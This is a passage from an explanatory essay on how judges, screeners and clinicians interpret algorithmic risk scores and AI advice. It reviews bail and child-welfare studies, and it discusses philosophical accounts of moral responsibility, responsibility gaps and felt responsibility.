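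The city also could not have used these results to discipline any judge, because most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably how each had performed. A court administrator could know that most judges' overrides were doing harm without being able to show that a particular judge's were. Still, the differences between judges were real. A judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

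### What the better judges used

About 10% of the judges in that city did better than the algorithm. To find out how, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had probably underperformed with the rest, whom they called high-skill.

The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was high-skill. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Giving discretion only to senior judges, or treating a high override rate as a warning sign, would therefore have done little to identify the judges who used discretion well.

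The difference seems to lie in how judges used facts that the algorithm left out. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could read much of what the judges had read. The less skilled judges were harder on defendants with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which was particularly predictive of misconduct. They were easier on defendants charged with violence against an adult, and on those whose reports listed aggravating factors such as a threat to a victim, although these facts did predict misconduct.

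To test this further, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The high-skill judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever they added to those inputs helped, while the other judges did worse than theirs. In the earlier framework, both groups saw facts missing from the data (*U*), but the less skilled judges' decisions contained more noise (*ε*).

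Judges' reactions to shocking cases are an example of noise. When a judge handles the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide, a rape or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the judge learns almost nothing about the next defendant. Yet over the judge's next four shifts, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, mostly for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and too small to distinguish from zero for white defendants. High-skill judges showed no detectable reaction.

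Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about what they considered when they set money bail. The high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic facts, especially race. With so few respondents, this is only suggestive.

The two groups also attached different conditions to release. The less skilled judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, whereas the high-skill judges more often imposed supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, and orders to stay away from a victim. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of the high-skill judges' advantage may have come from changing what defendants did after release, not only from better prediction.

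The results also bear on Kentucky, where a judge who departed from lenient advice more often for Black defendants might say that she knew things the score left out. She could be right, since equal scores don't guarantee equal risk. But in the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps among defendants who posed the same risk, so better use of the missing facts did not involve treating Black defendants more harshly. The Kentucky judge could still make this defence, but she would need to say what she knew that the score left out.

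### Child welfare screeners and wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether people notice when a system is wrong. Screeners on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

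For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a family with a long record as though it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some errors were large enough to put a case on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

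The screeners could have disagreed with wrong scores more often without spotting the errors. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, and a correct score usually agrees with that other evidence. Someone who ignored the score and judged every case on the call and the records would therefore also disagree with it more often when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues did find that screeners' decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, which suggests that they were not all ignoring it. But some of the apparent corrections could have come from screeners who discounted every score.

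Angelova and colleagues pointed out in a 2022 draft of their paper that the Allegheny study also can't be used to determine how much the screeners' discretion improved the accuracy of decisions. The study compares the screeners' choices with the score the tool should have shown, which is itself only a prediction. A screener who rejected a wrong score might still have made the wrong decision about the child.

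The evidence on race is more encouraging than the evidence from the courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change existing disparities. Another study, described in *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), found that call screeners in Pennsylvania narrowed the gap between Black and white children that the algorithm alone would have produced. These findings are compatible, because the screeners may have cancelled out a disparity that the tool would have added, leaving the gap about where it was.

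People sometimes miscalculated the sentence that Maryland's guidelines recommended. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. A judge who rejects only the errors that are too harsh may just prefer shorter sentences.

### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

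Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges, along with probation officers and staff of the sentencing commission that built the tool, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The commission found in its own early analysis that the tool had not affected sentences.

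Researchers often attribute this kind of behaviour to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on algorithms that may come from having seen them make mistakes. Pruss argues that distrust can't be the main reason here, since even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this tool. She points to the organisations around the tool instead.

The commission had spent years responding to public criticism, much of it about racial bias, by removing the most controversial parts of its risk assessment tool. An early version showed the judge a score and how it compared with other people's. The final version shows a small text box that reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is low-risk or high-risk, and "NA" if the risk is typical. "Additional Information" suggests that the judge order a report on the defendant's background before sentencing, but the judge can't tell from the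 box whether the risk is low or high.

Counties also differed widely in how often they ordered background reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. Where judges already order a report for almost everyone, a suggestion to order one presumably changes nothing.

These judges were in a sense discounting the output, but it's hard to see what they lost by doing so, and even harder to blame them. Any explanation for the wasted effort should come from the legislature that required the tool in 2010 and the commission that continued with it after removing most of its content. Commission staff told Pruss that the law left them no choice.

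Her sample is weak because only 17% of the 86 judges she approached agreed to talk, and she thinks they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most. If anything, that would strengthen the result, since judges who know less about the tool are unlikely to use it more.

### Modest effects and unrecorded reasons

The 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concludes that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Its best single piece of evidence is the Dane County trial of 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but they made no fewer mistakes than judges who didn't see it, either in releasing people who reoffended or in being too strict with people who did not. This held across race and gender.

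Older studies looked slightly more favourable. A 2019 analysis combining 22 of them found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and its authors rated the evidence as weak.

A study may find no average effect because a few judges use the tool to improve their decisions while others override it badly, and the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did differ that much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi don't claim to know whether the modest effects come from the judges or from the tools. Almost all of the good studies are from the United States, and they cover only a few tools. They provide little evidence about how people use a chatbot's advice, which may come as several paragraphs of argument with no score.

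The biggest gap in the research is why judges override recommendations, a question that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list among those research has barely begun to answer. Courts rarely record the reason, so researchers infer it from patterns. Stevenson and Doleac found leniency towards young defendants and connected it with a long legal tradition. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges were hard on defendants without telephones and called it noise. Both interpretations are sensible, but a judge who thought that a defendant without a telephone would miss his court reminders was reasoning from a relevant fact, even if she gave it too much weight. Her reason matters in deciding whether she deserves blame.

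People other than the judge may also reinterpret the score. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could add their own recommendation to the report before the judge saw it. They advised overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied pretrial officers at work and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures. When a judge follows an officer's advice to override the algorithm and detain someone, the court's data may record the override as the judge's own.

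Requiring judges to write down their reasons would help, but people don't always know why they decide as they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail judges who said they weighed many things, including employment, criminal history and ties to the area. But their decisions seemed to depend almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge like that could give her reasons honestly and still leave an appeal court with the wrong explanation.

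## Whether interpreting an output makes a person morally responsible

Court records can show that a group of judges decides badly, but whether one judge deserves blame depends on what she could have done and what she knew. The argument for holding users responsible runs as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if he or she had enough control over it, and knew or should have known enough about it.
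2. A user who decides what an AI output means, and acts on that reading, has enough control over the outcome and knows, or should know, enough about it.
3. So the user is morally responsible for the outcome.

The first premise is stronger than what many philosophers hold. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias counts an agent as responsible *only if* he knows the facts surrounding his action and can freely choose among alternatives, which leaves room for further requirements. Being responsible in this sense also doesn't always mean being to blame. A judge who knowingly took a small risk may have chosen well even if the case turned out badly. With that qualification, the first premise is plausible, and most of the argument's problems are in the second.

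Matthias illustrates the control condition with a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, because he had too little control. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that a device's operating instructions transfer control to the operator because he can learn from them what the device will do. The documentation of a risk score gives a judge similar control. A judge who knows from it what "high risk" covers but still reads the label as "violent" is responsible in the same way as the man with the ordinary candle.

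The knowledge condition requires that a person is aware, or in a position to be aware, of what she is doing, its probable consequences, its moral significance or her alternatives. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that people know their actions only under certain descriptions. A woman who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour knows that she is flicking a switch but not that she is killing someone. She is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the killing. Likewise, the judge in the bail example knew that she was jailing a man labelled "high risk", but not that she was jailing him mainly because he might commit something like another shop theft.

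### Whether a user needs the system's reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that a user often can't meet the knowledge condition unless the system explains its recommendation. In their example, a manager named Herbert uses a program to help him make hiring decisions. The program recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant, because it is biased against Black women. An accreditation body has approved the program, so Herbert reasonably believes that it has no such bias, and he rejects her. On their view, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he was in no position to know that he was doing so.

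An explanation could change this even if the program never used April's race directly. If Herbert learned that the program had relied on her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university was historically Black and compare her with similar candidates. He would then be able to tell that following the recommendation might be discriminatory.

In a second version, Herbert disagrees with the program's ranking. He has read the applications and put April in his top three because of her grades, a foreign language and work experience abroad, but the program leaves her out of its top three. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and he can't compare them with the program's. Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary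 and that he would not be directly responsible for it. They see a dilemma in which the program's advice is pointless if it matches Herbert's judgment, but undermines the responsibility he was there to take if it contradicts his judgment without explanation.

They concede that a track record would help. If Herbert knew that the program had usually been right when the two disagreed, he could defer to it without knowing why it disagreed this time. They reply that the user and the program may have equally good records, and that records are hard to compile for a task like hiring. The second point is fair, since a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

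But "arbitrary" seems too strong even without a record. Herbert can compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If he wrongly keeps April on the list, the company spends an hour interviewing her, and if he wrongly drops her, she loses a fair chance at the job. He could also use the interview to ask how long she expects to stay. People often have to decide when they can't settle a disagreement between two sources, and they can do it carefully or carelessly. Herbert would be responsible for deciding by coin toss if he could have interviewed April instead.

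The argument also has less force against users who misread an output than against users who follow one. Herbert lacks the program's reasons, but a person can know what an output means without knowing how the system arrived at it. The detectives who arrested Trevis Williams needed to know that a "possible match" was not an identification, which was stated in the report, and that he was eight inches too tall, which they could see. They didn't need to know which features of his face the software had matched.

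The system's reasons matter more when the user and the system each hold part of the relevant information. Baum and colleagues mention a system whose recommendation is the best one given its data, and a user who knows a further fact that, combined with that data, would make the recommendation look terrible. The user can't combine them without knowing what the system relied on. For instance, a bail judge who hears that a defendant has moved in with his parents can't tell how much this should change a score unless she knows whether the score depends on his old address.

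### Ignorance that a user could have avoided

Ignorance is a poor excuse when the person should have found out, and philosophers call such ignorance culpable. Baum and colleagues describe the resulting responsibility as indirect because the person is directly responsible for an earlier failure, such as not staying informed, and through that failure for the harm her ignorance caused. Herbert is not indirectly responsible because he had good grounds for trusting an accredited program.

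The Fargo detectives are harder to excuse. They could have learned which photograph the search had used with one phone call to West Fargo's police, and an arrest was at stake. Their chief attributed the mistake to a lack of knowledge, but that leaves open whether they should have known better. Pennsylvania's sentencing judges, by contrast, could not have learned from their tool's text box whether the risk was high or low, however carefully they read it.

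This reply has trouble with a detective who never considered that a search might have used the wrong photograph. He didn't decide to skip the phone call, so his failure to check was itself a result of ignorance. To blame him for that ignorance, we have to find a still earlier failure, and we may never find a moment when he knowingly did wrong. Some philosophers conclude that culpable ignorance is rare. I think most people would agree that the better answer is to define "should have known" by what a competent person in that job would have asked. Asking where a piece of evidence came from is an ordinary part of police work, so this standard applies to an experienced detective, though not to one in his first week.

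Chatbots make it easier to accept an output without questioning it. Klenk (2025) observes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that they invite people to treat them as collaborators and defer to their "judgments", even when people know that the system doesn't understand anything. This may lessen the blame for a patient who has no training and nobody else to consult, but it does little to excuse a doctor who pastes a chatbot's answer into a referral letter, since checking such letters is her job.

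Klenk also reports an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) that people who write with AI help can be to blame for a bad result but do not earn matching praise for a good one. The knowledge condition helps explain why. The doctor can be to blame for a bad letter merely because she failed to check it, but she deserves praise for an excellent one only if she contributed to its excellence.

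### Time limits and quotas

How much control a person has also depends on what they are controlling. Matthias thinks that a person can't supervise the software running sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, because it acts too fast and on too many variables. Baum and colleagues accept that a self-driving car may not have time to hand a decision to a human with an explanation, and that having nobody responsible may then be the lesser evil. Someone reading a score at a desk rarely has so little control, but her employer may still give her little freedom to act.

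A caseworker who must close 60 benefit files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If checking a fraud alert against bank statements takes half an hour, she can do it for only a few files. She can't prevent most alerts from going unchecked, but she chooses which files get a proper check and may be to blame if she chooses carelessly.

A quota for results restricts control differently. Suppose that an agency requires each caseworker to refer exactly ten families a month for investigation. The caseworker chooses the families but not the number. In a quiet month she has only nine serious cases, so she reads a "moderate concern" alert as serious to make up the tenth. She could have referred nine, so the quota didn't force this reading on her. How much the pressure excuses her depends on the penalty for missing the quota, and the threat of losing her job would excuse her more than the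 threat of a reprimand.

People can also be responsible for getting into a position where they have too little control. A caseworker who volunteers for a double load because it pays a bonus, knowing that she won't be able to check the alerts, can't later plead that she had no time. Her colleague who received the same load without being asked can. The manager who set the load had control over it in both cases. (What a workplace must provide for a person to oversee a system properly is a larger subject.)

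### Four radiologists

A scan shows a nodule, a small rounded growth, in a patient's lung. The hospital's software displays "possible cancer" and a score of 80. At this hospital, 40 of every 100 nodules with that score have turned out to be cancer, so the score is not a percentage chance of cancer. This nodule has a smooth edge, which makes cancer somewhat less likely. In every version of the case, a surgeon removes part of the patient's lung, and the nodule turns out to be harmless.

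| Radiologist | What she knows about the score | Time for the scan | What she reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 40 in 100 are cancer | Ample | "Possible cancer, less likely than not" |
| Brandt | Only the number 80 | Ample | "Probably cancer" |
| Costa | 40 in 100 are cancer | Twenty seconds | "Probably cancer" |
| Dunn | 40 in 100 are cancer | Ample | "Confirmed cancer" |

Ahmed meets both conditions. She doesn't know why the software flagged the nodule, but she can use its error rate to weigh the flag against what she sees, as Baum and colleagues allow. Her report is accurate. The patient reads it, can't face months of repeat scans, and chooses the operation. Ahmed is responsible for her report, but she did nothing blameworthy in it.

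Brandt doesn't know what the software's 80 means. She notices the nodule's smooth edge and would have called it probably harmless, but she takes 80 to mean an 80% chance of cancer and defers to it. She is to blame for not knowing the true figure if the hospital's guide gives it and she could have looked it up in two minutes, but not if the vendor has never released it. Even then, she knew that nobody had told her what 80 meant, and she could have described the smooth edge and quoted the software's words, "possible cancer". She is therefore still open to some blame for turning a number she didn't understand into a probability.

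The developer's responsibility also depends on what people knew about the program. Matthias discusses a program that looks for cancer cells in biopsy images and whose makers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. He excuses the programmer, provided people clearly know the program's limitations beforehand. A vendor who withheld the error rate from Brandt would not qualify for that excuse.

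The hospital's quota limits Costa's control. It gives her twenty seconds, which is too short to study the nodule's edge, so she isn't responsible for missing it. But she is responsible for writing "probably" rather than "possible", because she knew that a score of 80 meant cancer in fewer than half of cases, and "possible" would have taken no longer to write.

Dunn has the knowledge and the time. She writes "confirmed" to get the patient an early operation, though the word normally means that a pathologist has found cancer in a tissue sample. This is deliberate misuse. Her kind motive may soften the blame, but it doesn't make her less responsible. She would have been just as dishonest if the nodule had been cancer.

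Dunn also affects what the surgeon is responsible for. A surgeon who reads "confirmed" has little reason to consider a biopsy first, as they normally would after reading "possible cancer". Jing argues that readers should be able to return to the materials and the original judgement behind a claim, so that they can correct or withdraw it. Dunn's report prevents this because the surgeon never sees the word "possible".

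### When nobody seems to be responsible

Suppose now that Brandt could not have discovered the error rate, that she quoted the software faithfully, and that its developers tested it as well as anyone could. The patient has still lost part of a lung. A responsibility gap is a harm like this one, for which it seems nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Matthias introduced the idea for machines that keep learning while in use. A lift that adapts to the traffic in its building may leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and its manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable. He concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to take responsibility for what it does, and that holding people responsible anyway would be unjust.

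Many of the tools that people interpret don't fit this description. The PSA's weights are fixed, so its developer can't claim that it learned something unexpected in use. When a fixed tool leaves a responsibility gap, the cause is more likely to be ignorance that was nobody's fault. Baum and colleagues point out that developers often can't test for a bias because their data don't record the relevant characteristic, such as sexual orientation, and that even the best possible hiring system may treat a few unusual applicants unfairly.

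One proposed remedy is a human in the loop, a person who sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. This person is easy to identify and a plausible candidate for direct responsibility, but the remedy's proponents insist that she must also have the knowledge that responsibility requires. Their caution matters because it is much easier for an organisation to name someone as responsible for a decision than to make sure she understood it. If the organisation does only the first, it would be unfair to blame her.

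Not everyone agrees that a responsibility gap is always bad. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, societies commonly share the cost, for example through insurance. Baum and colleagues think this would not be enough for April. If nobody is responsible for the discrimination, she is in the same moral position as a woman harmed by a natural disaster, even though people built and used the system that wronged her. They also think that a manager who can be blamed will decide more carefully. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some gaps. Some choices, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, involve a serious wrong whatever is decided, and there is some value in sparing a person the burden of having made them. This defence doesn't extend to Herbert, who faced an ordinary hiring decision.

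Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. The view is appealing, since people who find that an old way of assigning responsibility no longer works can ask different questions, such as who should explain the harm or who should prevent the next one. But flexibility has limits if responsibility depends on control and knowledge. If a hospital appoints Brandt to answer for the software, for example, her appointment doesn't mean that she knew its error rate.

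Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that the two camps often misunderstand each other because they don't state their assumptions about what responsibility is. They trace much of the disagreement to which comes first, being responsible or being held responsible. If people must *be* responsible before others can rightly hold them responsible, a gap is possible whenever nobody meets the conditions. If being responsible depends instead on a community's practices of holding people responsible, the community may be able to close a gap by changing those practices. Tigard's position is much easier to defend on the second view.

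### Many hands

It is often difficult to hold anyone in particular responsible for a harm because many people's actions combined to cause it. Baum and colleagues define this as the "problem of many hands", which Dennis Thompson wrote about among public officials in 1980 and Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. It may be hard to discover who was responsible, or nobody may have been. Organisations can also exploit the confusion to avoid responsibility.

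In Costa's case, a developer chose a score that looks like a percentage, a purchasing committee bought the software, a manager set the quota, Costa wrote the report and a surgeon relied on it. Each might say that the harm would not have happened without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that dividing the work between people and software makes it even harder to tell who did what. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the responsibility gap is an old problem, either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a group, such as a company, can itself be responsible.

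Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, claims that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He means "strict moral answerability". A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener models this on the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

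By this standard, nearly everyone in Costa's case has to answer to the patient, because they all contributed to the operation and had a duty to guard against mistaken diagnoses. But Kiener excludes people whose contribution never took effect. If a second program would have made the same mistake but nobody ran it, its designer isn't answerable for this harm.

Kiener and Matthias disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Matthias asks whether anyone had the control and knowledge that would make it fair to hold them responsible, while Kiener asks who owes the victim an explanation. Many people can owe an explanation for a harm even if nobody is to blame for it. To those who still see a responsibility gap, Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it's unclear what further blame would achieve unless their answers reveal a fault. April's case is hard for him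 because Baum and colleagues think that an explanation would help her, but that a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone and demand amends. If Herbert and the developers were all blameless, though, her resentment would be natural but have no proper target.

Kiener admits that an abundance of responsible people creates its own difficulty. A patient can't question forty engineers, managers and testers, but picking one of them seems arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can solve this by volunteering. If the head of radiology offers to answer to the patient, nobody has singled her out unfairly, and she is accepting a responsibility she already had as one of the people who owed an answer.

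### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

Talk of "sharing" responsibility suggests a fixed amount, so that whatever the developer takes on, the user sheds. If *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the responsibility of person *i*, this picture says that everyone's shares add up to one:

*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*n*</sub> = 1

The alternative is that each person's responsibility depends only on facts about that person and the outcome. One way to write this is

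*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = *F*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *k*<sub>*i*</sub>, *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the person's control, *k*<sub>*i*</sub> is what she knew or should have known, and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much she contributed to the outcome. Nobody else's responsibility appears in the formula, so the total can be anything. It is zero in a responsibility gap, and it exceeds one if several people are each fully responsible.

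Kiener supports the second picture with a remark by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Being fully responsible is different from being solely responsible. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the murder. Treating responsibility as a fixed sum also has an absurd consequence, as an example in Indiana University's *who is responsible* shows. A man whose rival has fallen into a pit could recruit a million people to drop in one grain of sand each. If they divided the blame for the death according to their contributions, nobody would bear a significant share.

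A person's own contribution can still matter. Suppose a hospital operates only when two radiologists both report cancer, so neither report is enough alone. Kiener thinks each radiologist is answerable for the whole operation, since there is no half of an operation to answer for. He says it depends on one's theory of causation whether each is *less* responsible than a radiologist whose report alone would have been enough. If a cause is something that supplies part of what brings about the effect, each supplied less. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, each could have prevented the operation and did not. On either theory, responsibility depends on the part each report played, so the first radiologist's responsibility would be the same if the second report had come from a faulty program instead of a colleague.

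One person can also reduce another's responsibility by changing what the other person knows or controls. Dunn's deception changed what her surgeon knew, so the surgeon is less responsible for the needless operation than Ahmed's surgeon would be for an operation he hadn't thought through. If Dunn later confessed and accepted all the blame, that would not reduce her surgeon's responsibility any further.

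Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed sum. If the vendor hid its error rate, Brandt has an excuse because the vendor kept her from knowing what the score meant, but Costa has none for writing "probably", because she knew the rate. The fixed sum probably seems natural because compensation works that way. If the patient's losses come to $100,000 and the vendor pays $60,000, the hospital needs to pay only $40,000.

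## How AI advice changes users' own sense of responsibility

A person can be responsible for a decision without feeling responsible for it. Costa, the radiologist who wrote "probably cancer", knew that the score meant cancer in fewer than half of cases, so she was responsible for writing "probably". She might still feel that the software had made the diagnosis. Her felt responsibility (how responsible she believes she is) would then be too low. Felt responsibility can also be too high. The lorry driver in Bernard Williams's example will probably blame himself for a death he could not have prevented.

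Fear of sanction is different from a sense of responsibility. Costa might feel no responsibility for her report but worry that the hospital will discipline her, or she might feel guilty about a mistake that nobody will discover. AI advice could change her fear without changing her guilt. She may stop thinking about the decision if the advice makes her feel that it isn't hers, but if the advice only gives her an excuse to offer the hospital, she may think hard and choose whatever is easiest to defend.

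*How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, attributes a similar distinction to the philosopher Hans Jonas. He separated legal and moral responsibility, which other people enforce through compensation or punishment, from a *sense* of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions will affect oneself and others. The article reports a study of this sense in drivers of self-driving cars. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when operating such a car. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over, and their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to. People who say they accept responsibility may therefore do little to act on it.

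### Overseers with one option left

In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues tested whether people feel less responsible when an AI system narrows their choices. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. Thirty seconds into a flight, a sound signalled that the drone was in trouble, for example because of bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

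Participants chose actions for a drone, and a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe. It left one group a single action and other groups two, four or all six. The AI never removed the correct action, but the tenth flight had no correct action. The researchers made the drone crash on that flight whatever the participant did, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

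People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Having a second option seems to have mattered a good deal. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in felt responsibility among people with two, four and six actions, but they chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a smaller one.

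All four groups rated the developer about equally responsible, so the participants with one action did not shift their responsibility onto the developer. If people treated responsibility as a fixed sum, the developer's rating would probably have risen when the overseer's fell.

It is harder to say whether the participants' feelings were accurate. Nobody could have saved the drone on the last flight, so people with six actions had no more control over that crash than people with one. If they felt more responsible for it, they were reacting to the options on the screen, not to any real control. But the statement they rated did not specify which crash, so they may have been thinking of earlier ones as well. During the first nine flights, people with one action made better decisions than everyone else, because the AI had left them only the right answer. The others crashed more drones that they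 could have saved, and anyone who lost drones by choosing badly had good reason to feel responsible.

Faas and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were also amateurs and that no real drone or bystander was at risk. A professional who could lose her licence might feel responsible even when given only one option, or might resent the restriction and feel less responsible than these volunteers did.

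Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as users keep a meaningful choice. They warn designers against adding pseudo-choices, options that could not change the outcome, to create that feeling. However, accuracy in their study improved only for people with a single action, so the one design that prevented more crashes was also the one that made overseers feel less responsible.

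Most tools in courts and hospitals don't remove any options. A judge who reads "detention recommended" can still release the defendant, much as a participant in the drone experiment who had two actions could choose either. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a recommendation alone would make her feel less responsible, although the recommendation might still make her less afraid.

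### Recommendations as cover for judges

Albright's study provides evidence on this from Kentucky, which introduced recommendations after risk scores. It covers about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The state's tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, but the officer told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It left the scoring unchanged and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

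About 90% of defendants fell into the low and moderate levels, yet judges had been granting release without money bail in only about a third of cases. The legislature was therefore asking for far more leniency than judges had shown.

Albright models a judge whose only concern is her reputation. If she sets money bail, the defendant may be unable to pay and stay in jail, which costs her something. If she doesn't, he may miss court or commit an offence, and people will blame her. She sets money bail when

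*p*<sub>*d*</sub> × *c*<sub>*d*</sub> < *p*<sub>*m*</sub> × *c*<sub>*m*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*d*</sub> is the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, *c*<sub>*d*</sub> is what his detention costs her, *p*<sub>*m*</sub> is the chance of misconduct if she is lenient, and *c*<sub>*m*</sub> is what that misconduct costs her.

Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, a loss of 3 to the judge, and leniency has a 20% chance of leading to misconduct, a loss of 10. The expected loss is 1.5 for money bail and 2 for leniency, so she sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends leniency. If the defendant misbehaves, she can say she followed the recommendation, which reduces her loss from 10 to 6. The expected loss from leniency drops to 1.2, so she releases him, even though her estimate of his risk has not changed.

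Under the alternative theory, a recommendation affects a judge's decision only by giving the judge information about risk. Kentucky's recommendations should then have had no effect, because judges could already learn the risk level.

To measure the effect, Albright compared defendants with 13 points, who got the recommendation, with those who had 14 and did not. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Some of this gap had other causes, because defendants with 14 points carried the label "high" and more of them had felony convictions. Those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges were lenient with 16% of defendants who had 14 points, so this was an increase of about 40%.

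The law also required officers to mention the risk level in the phone call, which had been optional, so some of this increase may have come from judges reacting to information they had not used before. Albright estimated how common this was by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where defendants on both sides got the same recommendation. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives the 30–40% increase mentioned earlier.

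This rules out the theory that recommendations only inform judges, at least in Kentucky, but it doesn't prove that judges feared blame. Albright told the Minneapolis Fed that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". That is plausible, but court records don't show what judges feared, and two other explanations fit the same numbers.

One explanation is convenience. A judge who wanted to depart from the recommendation had to give the officer a reason. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, but a judge who decides a case in a few minutes may prefer not to bother. The other explanation is that judges took the law as guidance on how to weigh a defendant's liberty against the risk of misconduct. A judge who then gave liberty more weight would release more people even if nobody could blame her. Albright cites theoretical work by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) in which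 recommendations directly change preferences in this way.

The lowest-risk cases fit the idea of guidance rather well. Among misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright used this group to show that the recommendation mattered even when the risk level gave judges no new information. These defendants were also the least likely to embarrass a judge, so one might expect a smaller effect if fear were the whole explanation. The comparison isn't decisive, since judges who set money bail even for these defendants may have been unusually fearful.

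Albright also gives anecdotal evidence that blame plays a role. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Advice can also make disagreeing riskier. A school therapist, discussing software that flags patients at risk of self-harm, asked how anyone could let a patient go after such a warning.

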